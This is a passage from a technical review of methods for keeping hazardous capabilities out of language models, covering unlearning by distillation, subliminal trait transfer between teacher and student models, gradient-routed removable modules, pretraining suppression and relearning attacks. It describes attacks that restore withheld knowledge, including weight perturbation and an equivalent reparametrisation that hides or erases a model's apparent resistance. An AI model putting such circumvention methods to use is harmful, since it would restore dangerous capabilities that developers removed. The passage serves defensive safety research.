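Hazardous biology is harder than Korean to define with a few examples. Lee and colleagues encountered this problem when they applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight model with about two billion parameters, using the WMDP benchmark. They first tried unlearning with the benchmark's collections of hazardous and harmless papers, along with general text from Wikipedia. Methods other than RMU did badly, especially in biology. The researchers suspect that the model learned to tell the collections apart by features unrelated to hazard, so it reached a low training loss but still answered the test questions.

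They fixed this by using Google's Gemini Flash to turn each collection into questions and answers, so that the hazardous and harmless examples had the same format and differed mainly in content. They then made teachers with maximum entropy and RMU, copied them, damaged the copies with α = 0.25 and β = 0, and repaired the copies by distillation.

Seven attacks designed to restore the hazardous knowledge differed in the data, the format and the length of the training passages. Some also began by shrinking and perturbing the weights with α = 0.05. UNDO uses the same operation, but here the attacker uses it to weaken the safeguard before retraining. RepNoise withstood several of the other attacks but was much weaker against attacks that included this step.

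UNDO made both teachers more resistant to relearning in biology and in cybersecurity. But it also lowered the model's general performance, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and performance. UNDO had been well ahead of other methods with Korean and arithmetic, but here it was among the best options in biology and only competitive in cybersecurity.

Lee and colleagues attribute this result to too little distillation. In the earlier experiments, repairing a student with α = 0.6 had taken about 35 per cent of the pretraining corpus for language and 20 per cent for arithmetic. Gemma 2 2B had trained on two trillion tokens, and the researchers could distil on only 300 million, or 0.015 per cent. They could damage the model only lightly, because more heavily damaged models didn't recover their general ability. They also lacked the original corpus, so they used educational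 web pages, Wikipedia and synthetic conversations instead.

This explanation fits the figures. If Gemma needed the same 35 per cent as the language model, the repair would take 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times the number used. Another possible explanation is that hazardous biology shares far more with ordinary biology than Korean does with English, so removing it may do more damage to the model's other abilities at any scale. A distillation run of several hundred billion tokens would help to distinguish between them. The Gemma experiment supports the claim that damage and repair strengthen unlearning on realistic hazards, but it doesn't show that the method can match filtering on those hazards.

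### Whether a teacher can leak what it hides

The simplest leak comes from incomplete unlearning. A teacher trained to unlearn virology using scientific papers may still predict a forum post on the same subject well. The distillation corpus contains both kinds of text, and the teacher trains the student to predict any hazardous text in it that the teacher still predicts accurately. The problems with the WMDP collections suggest that this is a realistic danger. Distillation needs few labels only if unlearning generalises from a few examples to every form the subject takes.

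A capability could also pass to a student through text unrelated to it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described such an effect, which they called subliminal learning. They prompted a teacher model to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers began to name owls as its favourite animal. In their experiments, the preference passed between models derived from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

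Their theory explains why a shared starting point matters. In a simplified version, let the student have weights θ_0 and the teacher θ_0 + d, where d is small. Let J be the matrix that describes how a model's outputs on some text change when its weights change, so the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights move by

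s = ηJᵀJd,

and therefore s · d = η‖Jd‖², which is never negative. The step can't take the student away from the teacher, and it brings them closer whenever their outputs differ at all, whatever the text is about. The derivation depends on d being small, so it doesn't apply to a student with unrelated random weights. It also covers only one step, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theory does not guarantee the same alignment later in training.

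Capabilities, though more complex than preferences, can pass in this way too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to predict the output of a small random neural network that turns four whole numbers into four others, a skill no model could have met in pretraining. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. It then continued lists of words and answered ordinary requests, and the researchers removed any text containing digits or task-related words. They trained a student with the same base model on the teacher's probabilities for the remaining text. The student's predictions explained 38 per cent of the variation in the random network's outputs, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher's and 27 per cent for a simple linear formula. A student trained only on the words the teacher had chosen, without the probabilities, explained none of it.

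The difference between the two students matters here because Unlearn-and-Distill also trains on full probabilities, which carry much more information than the chosen words. Yet the same study suggests that using a different base model for the student can prevent the transfer. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, and training on its answers to unrelated requests raised the accuracy of a student from the same base from 27 to as much as 60 per cent. A student from a different family, Nemotron, scored 9.5 per cent after training on the teacher's answers and 9.3 per cent after training on answers from a model without the skill. Nemotron reached 81 per cent when trained on the task directly, so it could learn the skill but didn't pick it up from the unrelated text.

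A student can still pick up traits from a teacher with a different starting point. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) passed animal preferences between small models that differed in starting weights, training data, size and architecture. They counted a transfer as successful if a student favoured the animal more than every student in a control group did. The table gives their results for Pythia models, most with 160 million parameters, trained on number sequences.

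| What teacher and student shared | Successful transfers | Median rise in the animal's probability, where successful |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer between unrelated models was rare and usually tiny, although in one case the probability rose by 61 points. The results also suggest an easy precaution, giving the student new random weights instead of the ones the teacher had before pretraining. This may not always matter, since sharing those starting weights did not increase transfer in a second family of models, OLMo.

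The barrier weakened further when Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's full probability distributions. Preferences then passed between different models, with no consistent advantage for identical ones. Much of this transfer came through the probabilities for animal names, which the distributions included. When the researchers left those names out of the training loss, almost nothing passed from a 160-million-parameter model to a larger one. The equivalent leak from an unlearned teacher would be a slightly raised probability for a hazardous term, which a developer could look for in the teacher's predictions.

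A student at the very start of its training may be hard to influence. In Tang and colleagues' tests with full distributions, students taken from step 2,000 of a 143,000-step pretraining run picked up almost none of their teachers' preferences, even strong ones, but students from step 4,000 onwards did acquire them. This is only partly reassuring for Unlearn-and-Distill, because its student starts with random weights but keeps learning from the same teacher until it is fully trained. That student also trains on text much more varied than lists of numbers, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer across models is possible when the teacher's material covers a broad range of subjects.

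Researchers disagree about whether the effect would occur when training can change every weight, as it can in a fresh student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found the effect only with low-rank adapters of suitable size, and not under full fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise reports it only under low-rank training. It proposes that the student learns to add a fixed direction to its internal activations, in which case only fairly simple traits could be transferred. But Tang and colleagues obtained transfer under full fine-tuning in a 160-million-parameter model. Dubiński and colleagues also found that a single such direction reproduced their students' skills less well on unfamiliar inputs. Low-rank adapters probably strengthen the effect without being essential to it.

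Distillation seems to transfer specific facts less readily than general habits. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) identified 1,955 training examples that a teacher had memorised and an ordinarily trained comparison model had not. The distilled student had memorised 18 of them, or about 0.9 per cent. However, earlier work on translation models found that students usually do inherit what their teachers memorise, and *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) notes that leakage varies with the distillation objective. The teachers in these studies also weren't suppressing anything, so the figures can't be applied directly to an unlearned teacher.

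The relearning experiments are a better guide, because a student that had picked up a useful amount of the teacher's hidden Korean would have relearned the language sooner than the oracle. Lee and colleagues' best students had little or no such advantage, so at the scale they tested, subliminal transfer was too weak to undo the benefit of distilling into a fresh model. Larger teachers contain more knowledge, and their output probabilities may carry more of it, so the comparison would have to be repeated for them.

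Commercial developers often start a student from weights derived from the teacher, because it then learns faster. This may reintroduce the risk, since it would carry over part of the hidden capability directly and recreate the shared starting point that favours subliminal transfer. UNDO with a small α has the same weakness, since a student with α = 0.2 begins with its teacher's weights at four fifths of their original size.

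## Using hazardous data in pretraining without keeping the capability

Filtering throws away text that may contain useful knowledge, and the model still learns from any hazardous document that the labels miss. Two newer approaches use hazardous text during pretraining but aim to keep the capability out of the released model. The first uses removable modules, which store what the model learns from the hazardous text in weights that the developer can delete. The second, suppression during pretraining, excludes the text from ordinary training but uses some of it to make the model worse at the subject. If these methods withstand relearning as well as filtering does, a model can train on hazardous text without keeping the capability.

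### Reserving weights for the forget domain

In ordinary pretraining, any document can change any weight, so knowledge of virology spreads through the network alongside everything else. In 2024, Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing to keep it separate. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, showing how to change them to lower the loss on the current text. Gradient routing blocks part of the gradient when the text comes from the forget domain, so that this text mainly changes a reserved part of the network. After training, the developer deletes the reserved part.

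Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM). Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of blocks. Each block contains attention heads, which bring in information from elsewhere in the text, and a layer called an MLP, which processes each token separately. SGTM reserves a few attention heads and MLP units in every block. If θ_forget stands for the reserved weights and θ_retain for the rest, each batch of text has a different effect depending on its label:

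| Text in the batch | Weights used for prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget domain | All | θ_forget only |
| Labelled as retain domain | θ_retain only | θ_retain only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

During pretraining, the network predicts some ordinary text without the reserved weights, θ_forget, which trains the rest of the network to function when those weights are absent. After pretraining, the developer permanently sets θ_forget to zero.

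The original method blocked the gradient at the activations of certain layers. According to Shilov and colleagues, this distorted the updates to the remaining weights and still let text from the forget domain change some weights outside the reserved part. SGTM instead calculates the full gradient, then discards the entries for θ_retain.

### Hazardous text that the labels miss

The main attraction of reserved weights is that they may also capture what a model learns from hazardous text that nobody has labelled. Shilov and colleagues tested this with a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. They left some Spanish stories unlabelled, so training on those stories could change every weight.

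To measure how much Spanish reached the ordinary weights, they trained a series of standard models on all the English stories and varying amounts of Spanish. This showed how many Spanish tokens correspond to a given Spanish loss. They then defined leakage as

leakage = n_equivalent / n_unlabelled,

where n_unlabelled is the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens that the SGTM model read, and n_equivalent is the number that would give a standard model the same Spanish loss as the SGTM model has after deletion. When a fifth of the Spanish stories lacked labels, the model read 144 million unlabelled tokens but did only as well as a standard model that had read 965,000. The leakage was therefore about 0.007. A filter that missed the same stories would have a leakage of 1 by definition.

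Leakage stayed at or below 0.02 with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. These figures may be somewhat optimistic because deleting weights can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to some tokens, which exaggerates its loss. Shilov and colleagues correct for this in their other results but not in the leakage measurements.

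Cloud and colleagues had already suggested an explanation, which they called absorption. Training on labelled Spanish text makes the reserved weights specialise in Spanish. Those weights then respond strongly to unlabelled Spanish too, so training on it changes them most, even though the other weights can also change.

Shilov and colleagues looked for this effect by measuring the size of the gradient relative to that of the weights, ‖∇θ‖ / ‖θ‖, with all masking switched off. Spanish text produced much larger relative changes in the reserved weights than English text did, as the absorption hypothesis predicts. But both languages produced relative changes of similar size in the ordinary weights, which seems hard to reconcile with such low leakage. The researchers suspect the direction of the changes also matters. The experiment therefore supports the idea that absorption occurs, but doesn't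 fully explain how.

Real labels fail in less orderly ways. Shilov and colleagues also trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the tokens. They relied on Wikipedia's own topic classifier, which assigns whole articles to subjects, so articles labelled as medicine or chemistry still contained plenty of biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. They then fine-tuned each model until it matched the biology loss of an unfiltered one:

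| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

Deleting the reserved weights was therefore about as durable as filtering and about seven times as durable as RMU. SGTM's resistance may be partly due to a slightly weaker model overall, since its loss on general subjects was higher than the filtered models'. When the researchers stopped training the filtered models early to match SGTM's general loss, SGTM's relearning curve eventually converged with the weak filter's.

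### One module for each subject

SGTM produces one model with the capability and one without it. A provider that serves virologists, security researchers and the public needs more combinations. Roland and colleagues extend the idea with gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). They add a small MLP for each dual-use subject to every block, next to the large core MLP that all text uses. The output of the combined layer is

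h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σ m_i E_i(h_in),

where h_in is the layer's input, E_i is the module for subject i, and m_i is 1 if the module is switched on and 0 if it is off. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations from a single training run.

A batch of virology text passes through the core and the virology module. Training always updates the module, but it updates the core and the other shared weights only with a set probability. A higher probability makes the model better at virology when the module is on, but separates the capability less cleanly from the shared weights. A batch of ordinary text always updates the shared weights. Some ordinary batches also switch on and update one module chosen at random, so the core learns to work both with and without modules.

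Roland and colleagues tested this on models with 800 million parameters. The ordinary text was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, general scientific papers and computer code. The four restricted subjects, with about 40 million tokens each, were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialised or private codebase. The general papers had the same formatting as the restricted ones, so that a model couldn't score well on virology just by knowing how scientific papers look.

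They measured capability with a compute ratio,

R = s / s_0,

where s_0 is the final training step of an unfiltered model and s is the step at which that model had already reached the narrowed model's loss. A ratio of 0.6 means that the narrowed model does as well as the unfiltered one did 60 per cent of the way through its training. Unlike compute slowdown, which compares models of different sizes, the ratio uses the learning curve of a single unfiltered model.

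With the relevant modules deleted, GRAM had about the same loss on the restricted subjects as models trained separately on filtered data. It was also as resistant as the filtered models to relearning on about half a million tokens. Maximum entropy unlearning suppressed the subjects at first, but the same relearning reversed most of its effect. GRAM produced five versions of the model in one training run, whereas filtering needed a separate run for each.

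Roland and colleagues give exact figures for a smaller version of the experiment, which used 26-million-parameter models, synthetic children's stories and a shorter relearning attack. The table shows the average compute ratio on the story topics the models were meant to lack.

| Method | Before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtered model with adapters | 0.69 | 0.77 |
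| Maximum entropy unlearning | 0.84 | 0.98 |

In the 800-million-parameter experiment, half of the batches on restricted subjects also updated the shared weights. The model that remained after deletion had therefore trained directly on hazardous text, yet it was about as hard to retrain as a model trained on filtered data. This is good evidence that a model can resist retraining without having avoided all exposure, at least against an attacker with half a million tokens. The resistance seems to depend on a module being active during those updates and able to take up most of what was specific to the subject.

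Roland and colleagues also tested a simpler method. They trained a model on ordinary text alone, then added a separate low-rank adapter for each restricted subject. The shared weights were never trained on hazardous text, and the total computation was the same as for GRAM. At 800 million parameters, the adapters matched both GRAM and filtering. Their lower ratios in the table partly reflect a weaker model, since it also did worse on ordinary stories. But performance generally fell when several adapters were active at once, while GRAM's modules worked well together even though they had never been trained in that combination.

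### When half the labels are missing

GRAM had its clearest advantage when Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data. Filtering and adapters must treat unlabelled text as ordinary, so about half of the hazardous material reaches the shared weights. GRAM switches on and updates every module for unlabelled batches, so the modules can absorb the hazardous material in them. The compute ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and adapters.

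The gap was much larger than the 0.01 margin of error, but the removal was far from complete. A ratio of 0.60 still represents more than half of the unfiltered model's training, and these figures were measured before relearning. The test also put filtering at an unusual disadvantage, and absorption would offer less benefit to a developer whose filter misses as little as O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist seems to.

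Roland and colleagues offer absorption as a possible explanation but have not tested it directly in GRAM. Absorption would also depend on what the labels miss. In both this experiment and the Spanish one, the unlabelled text was of the same kind as the labelled text, so weights that had specialised in one would also respond to the other. If a classifier misses a whole category, such as informal forum posts, a module trained only on scientific papers may not respond strongly enough to absorb it.

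### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Developers of frontier systems need a method that works in large models, so Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size. They kept virology in each model and removed the other three restricted subjects.

The compute ratio on the removed subjects fell as the models grew, both for filtering and for GRAM, which followed filtering closely at every size. Rathi and Radford found the same trend for compute slowdown. Roland and colleagues explain it similarly, suggesting that more of a large model's improvement comes from specialised content, which the narrowed model can't learn from other subjects.

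Larger models also resisted relearning better, but the test became easier to withstand as models grew, because the attack always used about half a million tokens. If the restricted text was divided equally among subjects, the smallest unfiltered model read about 2.5 million tokens on each subject and the largest about 250 million. The attacker therefore had a fifth as much text as the smallest model had learned from, but only a five-hundredth as much as the largest had. The results show that a fixed collection of hazardous text is less useful against a larger model, but not that an attacker who can gather more text would face the same difficulty.

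Roland and colleagues trained each model only once at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, so the evidence is also weaker at those sizes. At 5 billion, GRAM did unexpectedly well on the virology it was supposed to keep. They regard that result as an anomaly caused by their training settings and expect that with better settings GRAM would again perform about the same as filtering. They also don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would preserve the separation.

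### Separate neurons for every source

GRAM requires the developer to decide in advance which subjects are hazardous. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a method meant to make any source of training text removable later, whether a single article, a publisher or a cluster of related pages. Each MLP layer has a set of shared neurons that are always active and a large pool of "sink" neurons. A random number generator uses the source's name to choose a small group of sink neurons, which are active whenever the model trains on that source. Switching off the group is meant to remove what the model learned only from that source.

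Their account of why this works resembles absorption. If a fact appears in only one article, that article pushes the shared neurons to learn it, but every other article pushes them in other directions. The article's sink neurons receive the same push with much less interference, so they learn the fact first. Once the model predicts the fact correctly, little error remains to train the shared neurons, and any trace of the fact in them fades. GRAM limits how often hazardous text updates the shared weights, whereas this method relies entirely on competition between neurons.

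In one test, Ghosal and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, then switched off the books' sink neurons. They fine-tuned the model on some of the book text and measured its loss on the rest. The loss fell at nearly the same pace as in a model that had never trained on the books. By contrast, fine-tuning reversed the effect of negative preference optimisation, an unlearning method, within ten steps.

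The method is difficult to apply to hazardous subjects because the developer must define the sources before pretraining, and a subject like virology is spread over many of them. Switching off neurons also offers no protection if the weights are public, because an attacker can switch them on again. The developer could permanently set the neurons to zero, but different sources share them. In a model trained on Wikipedia, each of about six million articles used 100 of the 8,000 sink neurons in a layer, so about 75,000 articles shared each neuron. Deleting the neurons for a large subject could damage what the model had learned from many other sources.

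### Training against the removed documents

Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, suppresses a capability during pretraining without deleting any weights at the end. It repeatedly trains the model against the forget domain, which is meant to make the capability hard to acquire later. They use a classifier to rank documents by medical content, then remove the most medical ones until a fifth of the corpus's tokens are gone. The most medical quarter of the removed text, equal to 5 per cent of the corpus, becomes the set of negative examples, D_F.

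After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, the model takes one suppression step. In its simplest form, this is

θ ← θ + cη∇L(θ; D_F),

where L is the cross-entropy loss on the medical documents, η is the current learning rate and c sets the strength of suppression. The plus sign makes this gradient ascent. Glarou and Jaggi used c = 3 for their largest model and c = 5 for the others. One extra step in 50 adds about 2 per cent to the computation.

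They used a stricter threshold for choosing negative examples than for removing documents, because wrongly removing a document on general biology only deprives the model of one source of knowledge, while using it as a negative example trains the model against the knowledge in it. At the threshold they chose, 94 per cent of the selected documents were medical, but the selection included only about half of all medical documents.

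The table shows how many tokens of PubMed articles each model needed to match the PubMed loss of an unfiltered model of the same size. RMU used as much medical text as suppression did.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and RMU | DETER | DETER relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million | 3.1 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million | 4.1 times |
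| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million | 13.5 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million | 20.4 times |

DETER's advantage over filtering grew with model size, even though suppression was weakest in the largest model. Recovering the capability still took very little training compared with pretraining. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of tokens needed for recovery under DETER rose about fivefold while the pretraining text grew ninefold, so recovery fell from about 0.017 to 0.010 per cent of the pretraining tokens. With filtering alone, the same share fell more than tenfold.

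Glarou and Jaggi also applied gradient ascent to a finished 521-million-parameter model, using the same medical documents and an additional term to protect its general predictions. That model needed only about 5 per cent more relearning than a model trained with filtering alone, whereas the DETER model needed 13.5 times as much. The difference must come from mixing suppression into pretraining. They suggest that suppression and ordinary training steps complement each other, since suppression opposes medical predictions while ordinary training keeps supporting useful predictions elsewhere.

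This would also explain why gradient ascent, a crude objective, did so well. In models with 113 million parameters, Glarou and Jaggi compared it with six alternatives, including maximum entropy and imitation of a small model that knew little medicine, and it gave the best balance between resistance and general performance. Gradient ascent tends to damage unrelated abilities when applied to a finished model, but here 50 ordinary steps follow each suppression step and can repair the damage.

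### Ignorance and active suppression

DETER removes too much by the standard that Yoon and colleagues propose for unlearning, and the resulting model does not resemble an oracle. At 1.03 billion parameters, filtering raised PubMed loss by 0.21, whereas DETER raised it by 8.04. On average, the DETER model gave the correct next token a probability about 3,100 (e^8.04) times lower than the unfiltered model did. A model never trained on medical text would do much better by drawing on general English and biology.

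Some of the relearning may therefore consist of repairing distorted predictions rather than learning medicine. But the RMU results show that a high starting loss alone doesn't make recovery slow. The loss fell more gradually in models treated with DETER than in those treated with RMU.

The durability of the suppression also depended on how the optimiser was set up. An optimiser keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to adjust each new step. Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for pretraining and suppression. When the two shared their averages, the model's medical loss was much higher at the end of pretraining, which would make sharing look like the better method on that measure alone, but nearly all the extra loss vanished within a few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing also did far more damage to the model's performance in biology.

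In the smallest models, suppression slowed relearning even when the medical documents stayed in the ordinary training data, but filtering them out as well gave a much better balance between slowing relearning and preserving general performance. Without filtering, the model learns medicine in most training steps and unlearns it in a few. Glarou and Jaggi warn that a larger model might have enough capacity to satisfy both objectives, keeping the medical knowledge despite the suppression.

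### When to intervene

Rathi and Radford found that filtering has to begin early. Suppression may not have to, because the filter can keep medical documents out from the beginning while the suppression steps start later. Glarou and Jaggi tested three starting points for suppression, using the same number of steps each time and adjusting their strength to keep general loss similar. The table shows how many times more relearning each model needed than one with filtering alone.

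| Parameters | Suppression from the start | From 20% of training | From 60% of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 224 million | 4.1 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| 521 million | 13.5 | not reported | 16.0 |

Starting suppression 60 per cent of the way through training gave the most resistance to relearning at every model size. Runs that started later had more closely spaced suppression steps, but the spacing doesn't explain the result. When the smallest model had equally frequent steps from the beginning, it was only 2.8 times as resistant as a filtered model.

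In the 521-million-parameter model, an early start kept about 85 per cent of the resistance and did less damage to the model's ability in biology. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model may first need to develop distinct internal representations of medicine and neighbouring subjects. Before then, training against medical text could disrupt features the model needs for other purposes. Larger models may develop these representations earlier in training and so benefit from earlier suppression. Nobody has yet checked this explanation by examining the representations.

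In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had asked a similar question about safe behaviour. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, using only safe text for the first 0, 20 or 60 per cent of training. They then added examples of refusals, along with harmful web pages that a language model had rewritten to explain the dangers. Some runs also included tags that marked harmful text. A fourth version was trained only on safe text.

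With ordinary text generation, the models that began these interventions at 20 or 60 per cent were the safest before any further training, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the model that began at 20 per cent was the safest. The results changed when Sam and colleagues used the tags during generation, with a program that compared several possible continuations and discarded those most likely to lead to a harmful-text tag. This worked best when the tags had been present from the start, probably because the model had more time to learn what they marked.

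The starting time also changed how much safety material each model saw. Sam and colleagues point out that safety didn't rise steadily with the amount, so quantity alone can't explain the results. Their study supports the idea that timing matters, but it doesn't settle when to suppress knowledge, because a model needs examples of harmful requests to learn to refuse them, whereas DETER aims to leave it unable to help with them.

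### How long the advantage lasts

As with token filtering, a model treated with DETER matches the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed articles before it recovers the medical facts. When the 521-million-parameter model had reached that point, its loss on the correct answers to medical questions was still 2.32 higher than the unfiltered model's.

Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their largest model to 16 million tokens. Its loss on medical answers stayed higher than that of the model trained with document filtering alone, so suppression still helped up to that point. But by the end its loss was no higher than that of a model trained with token filtering. These two losses also converged earlier in the attack at 1.03 billion parameters than at 521 million.

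DETER's advantage over token filtering therefore depends on the measure. On PubMed loss, DETER needed about nine times as much relearning at both of these sizes. On medical questions, the advantage was temporary and seemed to shrink as the models grew. Suppression may mainly delay the recovery of medical vocabulary and style, and have less effect on how quickly the model learns the facts. Combining it with token filtering might make the facts harder to recover too, but Glarou and Jaggi have not yet tried that.

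They also pretrained each model only once and averaged over repeated fine-tuning runs, so their averages do not show how much the results would vary between pretraining runs. They have not compared DETER with SGTM either, so it is unclear whether a developer with imperfect labels would do better to train against the hazardous text or to collect what the model learns from it in weights that can be deleted.

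## How much retraining restores a withheld capability

In published studies, filtered models needed between about 100,000 and roughly a billion tokens of retraining to recover the withheld capability. Some of this range comes from differences between models and subjects, but much of it comes from how each team ran its relearning attack and decided when the capability was back. The largest token count comes from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, in which Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues pretrained protein models without viral sequences and then fine-tuned them on those sequences.

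### Recovery cost as a share of pretraining

One way to put the figures on a common scale is to divide the tokens used in relearning by the tokens used in pretraining:

share = T_relearning / T_pretraining.

The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues were retrained on 305 million tokens, about 0.055 per cent of the 550 billion used in pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi used about 20 training tokens per parameter, so their 1.03-billion-parameter model was trained on about 20.6 billion tokens.

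Maiwald and colleagues report that restoring the capability in their largest model took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs of computation, where an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. They scored the model after 500, 1,500, 3,000 and 5,000 fine-tuning steps, and by their formula for computation, the exaFLOP range corresponds to recovery between 3,000 and 5,000 steps. At 262,144 tokens per step, that is 0.79 to 1.31 billion tokens. Pretraining used 315 billion tokens, in 150,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each.

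Shilov and colleagues trained their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia models with a compute-optimal budget. If that means the usual 20 tokens per parameter, they pretrained on about 5.1 billion tokens.

| Model | Forget domain | Relearning tokens | Pretraining tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi, document filter, 1.03 billion parameters | Medicine | 0.10 million | 20.6 billion | 0.0005% |
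| Glarou and Jaggi, DETER, 1.03 billion | Medicine | 2.09 million | 20.6 billion | 0.01% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, document filter, 6.9 billion | Hazardous biology | 305 million (recovery incomplete) | 550 billion | 0.055% |
| Maiwald and colleagues, protein filter, 3 billion | Viral proteins | 790 million to 1.31 billion | 315 billion | 0.25–0.42% |
| Shilov and colleagues, weak document filter, 254 million | Biology | 85 million | about 5.1 billion | about 1.7% |

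The table can't plausibly be read as a ranking of durability. One document filter would be more than 3,000 times as durable as another, which is too large a gap for differences in filter quality to explain.

### Why the shares cannot be ranked

The 0.055 per cent figure is the length of the attack that O'Brien and colleagues chose. Their filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one when it ended, so full recovery with the same settings would have taken longer. The other rows give the point at which a narrowed model caught up.

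The amount of retraining needed also depends on how low a loss the model has to match. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model learned medicine from educational web pages, so it had little exposure to the PubMed articles used to set the target. Its loss was therefore probably easy to match, and the narrowed models matched it while still far behind on medical questions. Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered model had trained directly on Wikipedia's biology articles, so its biology loss was harder to match.

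The amount of retraining needed also depends on whether recovery is measured by loss or by exam accuracy. A model's loss usually improves smoothly as it learns, but its accuracy can stay near chance until it knows enough to prefer the right answer. Glarou and Jaggi avoided accuracy for this reason, since their models were small. An attack scored by exam accuracy, like that of O'Brien and colleagues, may seem to make little progress even while the model is learning.

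The percentages also depend on how much pretraining each model had for its size. Glarou and Jaggi's models were pretrained on about 20 tokens per parameter, O'Brien and colleagues' on about 80, and the largest protein model on about 105. If O'Brien and colleagues had stopped at 20 tokens per parameter, pretraining would have taken 138 billion tokens. The same attack would have needed the same amount of training, but it would have come to 0.22 per cent of pretraining instead of 0.055 per cent.

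The teams also put different amounts of effort into their attacks. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate and schedule that reached the target with the fewest tokens, while the protein study and the hazardous-biology study each report a single learning rate. The protein study also could not have detected a very fast recovery, because its closest checkpoints were 500 steps, or 131 million tokens, apart. That is about 1,300 times as many tokens as the filtered medical model needed.

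Token counts can overstate how much text an attacker must collect, because they include repeated text. O'Brien and colleagues trained on the same papers twice, so about half of the 305 million tokens were repeats. In the protein study, 1.31 billion tokens came from 434,907 sequences, each cut off at 1,024 tokens, so training took at least about three passes through the data.

A model may also relearn slowly because it is weaker in general. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM, their method of storing biology knowledge in removable weights, with equally weak models trained on filtered data. They concluded that general weakness did not explain SGTM's resistance to retraining. They also concluded that SGTM had erased some of the biology only superficially, so that part came back more easily than the rest.

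### The same model in a different form

Two models can have different weights but produce exactly the same outputs. Fine-tuning changes the weights individually, so an attack can restore a withheld capability faster in one model than in the other.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) applies this idea to the models that O'Brien and colleagues released. Without any training or data, the researchers converted the weights into an equivalent form that left each model's behaviour unchanged. Under their attack, this conversion could erase or even reverse the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one.

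The paper also gives a theoretical reason why removing all information about the hazardous data doesn't set a minimum on the retraining needed to recover the capability. If a filter is perfect, the mutual information between the hazardous data and the trained weights is zero, which is close to Deeb and Roger's definition of removal. But the model can still have learned features from harmless text that make the subject easy to pick up.

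The attack lasted only 293 updates, compared with 10,000 in the original experiment, and the researchers limit their conclusion to these runs. Still, the size of a recovery gap is weaker evidence than it seemed. A developer could make a model look more durable by changing the form of its weights, and an attacker who noticed could reverse the change. The result doesn't show that the filtered models had hidden knowledge of virology, and their near-chance scores on questions without visible options still need explaining.

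### A protein model without viruses

Protein language models are trained on chains of amino acids instead of words. ESM-2, one of the most widely used families, learns to predict hidden amino acids in a protein from the rest of the chain. Biologists use such models to estimate how a mutation will affect a protein, or which parts of it touch when it folds. The same abilities could help someone design a dangerous virus.

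Maiwald and colleagues trained their own ESM-2 models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on a public collection of about 50 million protein sequences. At each size they trained one model on the full collection and others on filtered versions. Each broader filter removes everything that the narrower ones remove, along with additional sequences.

| Filter | What it removes | Sequences removed | Share of collection |
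|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | All viral proteins, and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| Tier 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Tier 2 | Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Tier 3 | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

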